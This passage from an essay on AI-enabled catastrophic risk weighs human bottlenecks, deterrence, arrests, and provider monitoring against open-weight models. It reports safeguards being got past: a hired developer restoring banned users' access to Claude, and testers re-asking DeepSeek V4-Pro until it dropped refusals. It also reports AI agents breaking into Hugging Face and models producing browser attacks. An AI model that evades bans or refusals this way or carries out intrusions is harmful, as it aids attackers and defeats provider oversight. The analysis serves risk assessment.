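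Some companies' safety thresholds involve increases of about this size. Jackson and colleagues list one from the AI company Magic. A model crosses it by making it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. If the expert's labour is the main cost, a model can cross this threshold only when the human share is 10% or less.

In the formula, h is a share of the work people would have done without AI. Anthropic's figures for GTG-1002, which put people's share of the effort at 10 to 20%, may measure something else. If they do measure h, the formula gives an increase of five to ten times.

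Agents also do a lot of work that no person would have bothered with. Suppose people spend ten hours on an operation and AI does work that would take a person 90 hours. The human share looks like 10%. If half of the AI's work was useless, people working without AI would have needed only 55 hours. The true human share is then 18%, and AI can speed up the operation by at most 5.5 times.

Other errors push the estimate in the opposite direction. The formula should use the share of work that *must* stay human, but operators may make decisions that they could have left to AI. Work that people do once and reuse, such as writing scaffolding, also adds less to each operation as the number of operations grows. The true limit for GTG-1002 could therefore be higher or lower than five to ten times.

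Statistics about many attackers are also hard to use. Among the accounts that Anthropic banned, 6.5% used Claude to move through a victim's network, but Guru and colleagues report that this accounted for only 0.7% of the 13,873 actions they recorded. Neither number measures how much of the attackers' effort went into this, because a recorded action could represent a minute of work or a week.

Staff numbers are closer to the formula's inputs. In the scam division in Myanmar, 13% of the staff did work other than finding victims and building their trust. If AI took over finding victims and building trust, and the other tasks stayed the same, the division could handle about 7.7 times as much business per worker. The real limit might be higher, since a compound with fewer captives needs fewer managers, or lower if the money launderers couldn't keep up.

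Operators may already be rationing their time. The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 had agents scouting organisations around the world, but Anthropic reports that the group's members did hands-on work only against victims in China. Anthropic doesn't explain why, and the group may have had reasons other than saving time.

The limit applies to each operator, so a group can exceed it by recruiting more operators, if enough skilled people are willing. It restricts the number of operations but not how harmful each one is.

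### How long the opposition lasts

Whether weak adversarial skill protects the public depends a good deal on how long an operation has to keep beating its opponents.

In some operations, the attackers don't have to overcome any more opposition once they have acted. The bombers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs had nothing left to do after the explosions. Thieves who only want to copy data are finished once they have it, although extortionists then have to deal with the victim. A disease that spreads faster than health officials can contain it needs no further work from its makers.

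A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could do something similar. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a small survey of experts about AI that could help attackers make one. If such AI were widely available, the experts' median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 would roughly triple. That much damage would be at least ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe. Defenders can repair the flaws a worm uses, much as health officials can slow an outbreak, but the worm's makers don't need to persuade anyone while defenders respond.

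Attackers can also give defenders less time to respond by working faster. Murray and colleagues cite figures from the security company Secureworks showing that the average time ransomware attackers spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than one day in 2023, probably because defenders had got better at detecting them. Most criminals were not yet relying on AI, which can speed up attacks further but at present also tends to be noisy, and so easier to detect. If defenders have a 10% chance of detecting a quiet intruder each day, the intruder has about a 35% chance of lasting ten days. A noisy agent that finished in one day would do no better if defenders had a 65% chance of detecting it that day.

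In other operations, attackers face repeated opposition. GTG-20006 had to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, and North Korean workers have to pass new identity checks for each job. If an attacker must win every encounter and has a chance q of winning each, the chance of winning n in a row is q^n. If q is 0.9, the attacker gets through ten encounters about 35% of the time and 50 encounters about 0.5% of the time.

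But many criminals, such as scammers, don't have to win every encounter, so their average result matters more than a long run of successes.

In a third group of operations, opposition never ends. A scam compound needs protection from the police for as long as it operates, and an armed movement has to survive air strikes for as long as the war lasts. A new dictator has to keep preventing coups year after year. A ruler with a 90% chance of surviving each year has about a 35% chance of lasting a decade. An AI that is easily fooled would be a serious liability in these operations, because opponents would have years to find out how to fool it.

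The sceptic's argument is strongest for catastrophes that require someone to keep defeating opponents, such as holding a country by force. Rulers and commanders who are already good at this are the most likely to succeed, and AI could help them by replacing subordinates who might refuse orders. The argument is weakest where opposition ends early, because a group then needs adversarial skill for only a limited time.

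That time can still be long, as it probably would be for anyone making a contagious weapon in secret. AI would increase the danger in two ways if it made the work both faster and more likely to succeed. With a 5% chance of discovery each month, a three-year project has about a 16% chance of staying secret, while a six-month project has about a 74% chance. The shorter project would make the group more than four times as likely to avoid discovery, even if its members were no better at hiding.

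## How many people could supply the skill, and what can stop them

A weapons project won't start unless somebody wants the catastrophe, however well its members could hide it. Plenty of people in crime, war and espionage are good at beating opponents, but few of them want to kill thousands of strangers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discusses a similar mismatch between skill and motive in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the dangers of AI much more powerful than today's.

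### Ability without motive, and motive without ability

Amodei argues that mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and that people who have one usually lack the other. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but can't make a virus. Amodei fears that AI will end this protection by guiding the loner through the work of making one.

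Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against his argument. He replies that if an attack takes great ability, the people who succeed will have it, however rare it is among those who want to attack. His reasoning is sound, but it also means that we can learn little from successful attacks about how many would-be killers lack only the ability.

His evidence that AI already supplies some of that ability is weaker. He writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial with novices, which used models from the same period, estimated a smaller increase, and its results were also consistent with no increase.

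Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument concerns motive. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim and doesn't suit people with military fantasies. It may also take months of patience, which most disturbed people don't have. He adds that mass killers tend to copy each other. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change. If killers copy each other, many won't choose a method just because it would kill the most people.

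But a single case can start a fashion. Ackerman and Jacome warn in *WMD Terrorism* (2018) that one successful attack with a weapon of mass destruction could set off others by showing that it can be done. Amodei thinks an attack probably wouldn't come as soon as AI made one widely possible, but he still calls the lack of motive "very flimsy protection", because the motive has to arise only once.

### The protection that adversarial skill might add

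Amodei's loner would still need adversarial skill to obtain materials, hide the work and cope when something went wrong, and that need could preserve some of the protection.

Suppose 1,000 people in a large country want to kill as many others as possible, and one in 100,000 such people could make the weapon without AI. The expected number who could do it is 0.01. If AI gave all 1,000 the technical ability, which current models don't do, and one in 20 had enough adversarial skill to finish a secret project, 50 people could do it. The need for adversarial skill would rule out 95% of them, but the country would still be in far more danger than before. If only one in 10,000 had enough adversarial skill, the expected number would be 0.1.

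Nobody has measured this share. It could be higher than the same share among people with technical ability, because people often learn adversarial skill in gangs and wars, where they also get used to violence, which doesn't happen during a biology doctorate. But people who last a long time in dangerous trades tend to be cautious, so they may be less likely to plan a massacre.

A loner may also need less of this skill than a group does. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence researcher who seems to have posted the anthrax letters of 2001, became a suspect only after about five years. Ackerman and Jacome write that plots by lone actors are among the hardest to detect.

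The defenses can also be weak. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu.

AI could weaken a different protection by reducing the need for accomplices. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. They are reassured that an attempt would be much harder for one person than for a group, whose members would usually all have to share the aim. Few ideologies could unite such a group. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest apocalyptic faiths, extreme environmentalism and a philosophy that would end human life in order to end suffering. An AI that could replace the other members would make a shared ideology unnecessary.

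### Criminals, states and terrorists

Plenty of criminals are willing to use AI, but most want money and have no reason to cause a catastrophe. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that an AI capability does more damage when it appeals to someone who is both extremely capable and eager to cause a lot of harm.

States have the skill and sometimes want to do great harm, but they can expect retaliation. Let q be the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, P the cost of the retaliation to the attacker, and G the attacker's gain. A rational state holds back when:

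q × P > G, or equivalently q > G / P

A 25% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker who would lose four times what they gain from the attack, but the chance has to exceed 50% if the loss would be only twice the gain.

AI may lower q. CSIS warns that AI makes attackers' code look more alike and removes the language errors that help investigators identify them, which weakens indictments, sanctions and diplomatic pressure. Anthropic says the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it. If q fell from 60% to 30%, a state would still hold back in the first example but not in the second. Deterrence is therefore likely to fail first for spying and theft, where the punishment is usually mild, and last for mass killing, with the worrying exception of an engineered outbreak that looked natural.

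Deterrence between states also does little to stop a leader from seizing power at home. Amodei worries most about large actors when the risk is seizing power, which requires overcoming everyone else. When the risk is destruction, he worries more about small actors, because there are more of them and some kinds of attack are much easier to carry out than to defend against.

Terrorists are the group most likely to want mass death, but many of them don't. Schmid (1997), in *Terrorism and The Use of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recalls the saying that terrorists want a lot of people watching rather than a lot of people dead, and notes that the risk would be low if this were true of all of them. Forest (2012), in *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism*, calls it ill-informed to assume that terrorists will seek weapons of mass destruction because they want to kill as many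 people as possible.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes most terrorists as impulsive and incompetent, and writes that the most common number of casualties in an attack is close to zero. He also says they neglect simple methods that would kill far more people. If he is right, AI that made a difficult method easier would change little for most of them.

The record up to 2018 broadly supports him. Ackerman and Jacome report that a University of Maryland database had more than 517 cases since 1990 in which groups or individuals outside government sought or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None was an unequivocal attack with a weapon of mass destruction. Ackerman and Jacome also describe most terrorists as conservative and imitative in their choice of weapons.

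The exceptions matter more than the typical terrorist, though. Ackerman and Jacome note that the Provisional IRA built its own mortars and the Colombian rebel group FARC built submarines in the jungle. Both did serious engineering in secret while governments hunted them. Neither was trying to end civilisation, but both show that a group can combine adversarial skill with technical skill if it has money, expertise, a safe place to work and a willingness to learn.

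### Hired help, insiders and escalation

Someone with the motive but not the skill may be able to hire a person who has it. Virologists, for example, paid a developer who restored their access to Claude after a ban. A hired helper doesn't have to want a catastrophe and may not know what the customer is planning.

Ackerman and Jacome think most international crime groups would see no profit in helping terrorists get weapons of mass destruction. But they warn that some might help because of family ties or a shared ideology, or because the terrorists tricked them. The buyer also takes a risk in approaching strangers, since they say police and intelligence agencies have become good at using stings to recover nuclear material from the black market.

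An insider can avoid much of the opposition that an outsider would face. Ivins worked with anthrax as part of his job, so he didn't have to deceive a supplier or hide a laboratory. The letters killed five people and made 17 others seriously ill. AI could help a technician who has laboratory access but lacks a senior scientist's knowledge, though it can't provide the access.

Escalation could turn a modest attack into a catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how terrorists might try to start a nuclear war by staging an attack that seemed to come from a rival state. AI could help them forge the evidence. The terrorists would need far less technical ability because the states would cause the destruction. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider the plan unreliable. It works only if political leaders react as the terrorists hope, and probably only during a crisis.

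Escalation can happen even if nobody wants a war, because a government that finds an intruder in its power grid can't easily tell whether the intruder is a thief, a spy or an enemy preparing to attack.

### What a human operator gives the police

Police can arrest the person operating an AI model. If AI lets one skilled person run five or ten times as many operations, arresting that person also stops five or ten times as many. Arrests help most when such people are hard to replace.

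The threat of arrest deters people who have something to lose. A thief wants to be free to spend the money, and a paid helper may decide that the fee isn't worth a prison sentence. The threat does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or a hacker whose own government protects them.

Groups that recruit also give the police a chance to plant an informer or persuade a member to become one. AI makes this harder by letting groups stay small, and a loner who talks only to a chatbot has no accomplices who could inform the police.

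Payments can also expose an operation. The North Korean workers' scheme had to pay its American helpers and send wages abroad, and a ransomware group has to collect its ransoms. Investigators can look for such payments. A person who wants only destruction has no income to hide, and if AI replaces paid staff, there are fewer payments to trace.

Ackerman and Jacome suggest how to choose between watching people and controlling technology. A dangerous group has to learn about a technology, decide to pursue it and succeed in getting it. Governments should watch the groups if only a few will get through all three steps, but controls on the technology make more sense if many could adopt it easily. AI is already very easy to adopt, which makes the companies that run the models important to controlling it.

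### What an AI provider can see

An operator who relies on a commercial model has to send requests to a company that can read them, refuse them, ban the account and alert the authorities. Amodei writes that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons are meant to stop a model from helping someone through obscure steps over weeks or months, so someone who extracts a single fact hasn't necessarily beaten them. For some models, these filters account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei worries that competitors will remove theirs to save money, since no law required companies to keep them when he wrote.

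Stolen keys, resellers and new accounts opened after a ban can hide who is asking, but the requests still reach the provider, whereas requests to an open-weight model don't reach its developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can often undo this training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

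Open-weight models are also cheap. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

The best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, which only their developers can release. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the lag depends partly on how one converts points into time.

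For hacking, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October. Public tests may understate the lag by almost a factor of two, according to *how far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum.

Even if the lag were a year, provider monitoring would protect the public only from the newest abilities. A criminal racing to exploit a flaw before the victim fixes it may need the best model now, but someone planning a secret weapons project over several years can wait a year. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and they may need it. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that developers had published but users hadn't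 yet received.

Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that hospitals can't adapt within a week, as a ransomware crew can. As of August 2026, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of advanced models reportedly didn't cover open models.

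### Lower risk, or the same risk from different people?

AI agents' weakness against opponents may lower the total risk, because an AI that needs a skilled human partner will seldom find one who wants a catastrophe. Alternatively, it may mainly shift the risk from AI acting alone to people misusing AI.

The two readings can both be partly right. They disagree over how much agents' weakness at beating opponents reduces the risk from misuse. Suppose that without this weakness there would be a 4% chance of catastrophe from AI acting alone and another 4% from misuse, and that the weakness cuts the chance from AI acting alone to 0.5%. If suitable human partners are very rare, the chance from misuse might also fall to 0.5%, for a total of about 1%. If they are easier to find, it might fall only to 3%, for a total of about 3.5%. That is less than half the original total of about 8%, but misuse accounts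 for about 86% of it.

An AI agent's lack of adversarial skill could increase misuse, because criminals benefit from a model that is easy to fool. A model that was harder to fool might be more dangerous acting alone but less useful to criminals. This is the best argument that the lack of skill shifts the risk from models acting alone to people misusing them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the two dangers can exist together, so one doesn't have to shrink when the other grows.

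The two readings make different predictions:

| | Scarce partners lower the total risk | The risk mainly shifts to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets better at technical work but stays easy to fool | Catastrophes remain rare, because few skilled people want one | Catastrophic misuse becomes more likely |
| Police arrest important operators | Attacks fall for a long time | Others soon replace them, or customers hire new help |
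| Open-weight models catch up | Little changes, because people are the bottleneck | Misuse rises as monitoring loses its value |
| Agents become good at beating opponents | Total risk rises sharply | AI acting alone becomes a larger share of the risk, and the total rises less |

Skilled partners are already plentiful for theft and espionage, as the second reading predicts, but they look scarce for mass killing, which fits the first. However, Ackerman and Jacome's figures end before capable chatbots existed. They measure how seldom motive, adversarial skill and technical ability came together when technical ability was much harder to get, so they can't be used to tell how many people had both motive and adversarial skill.
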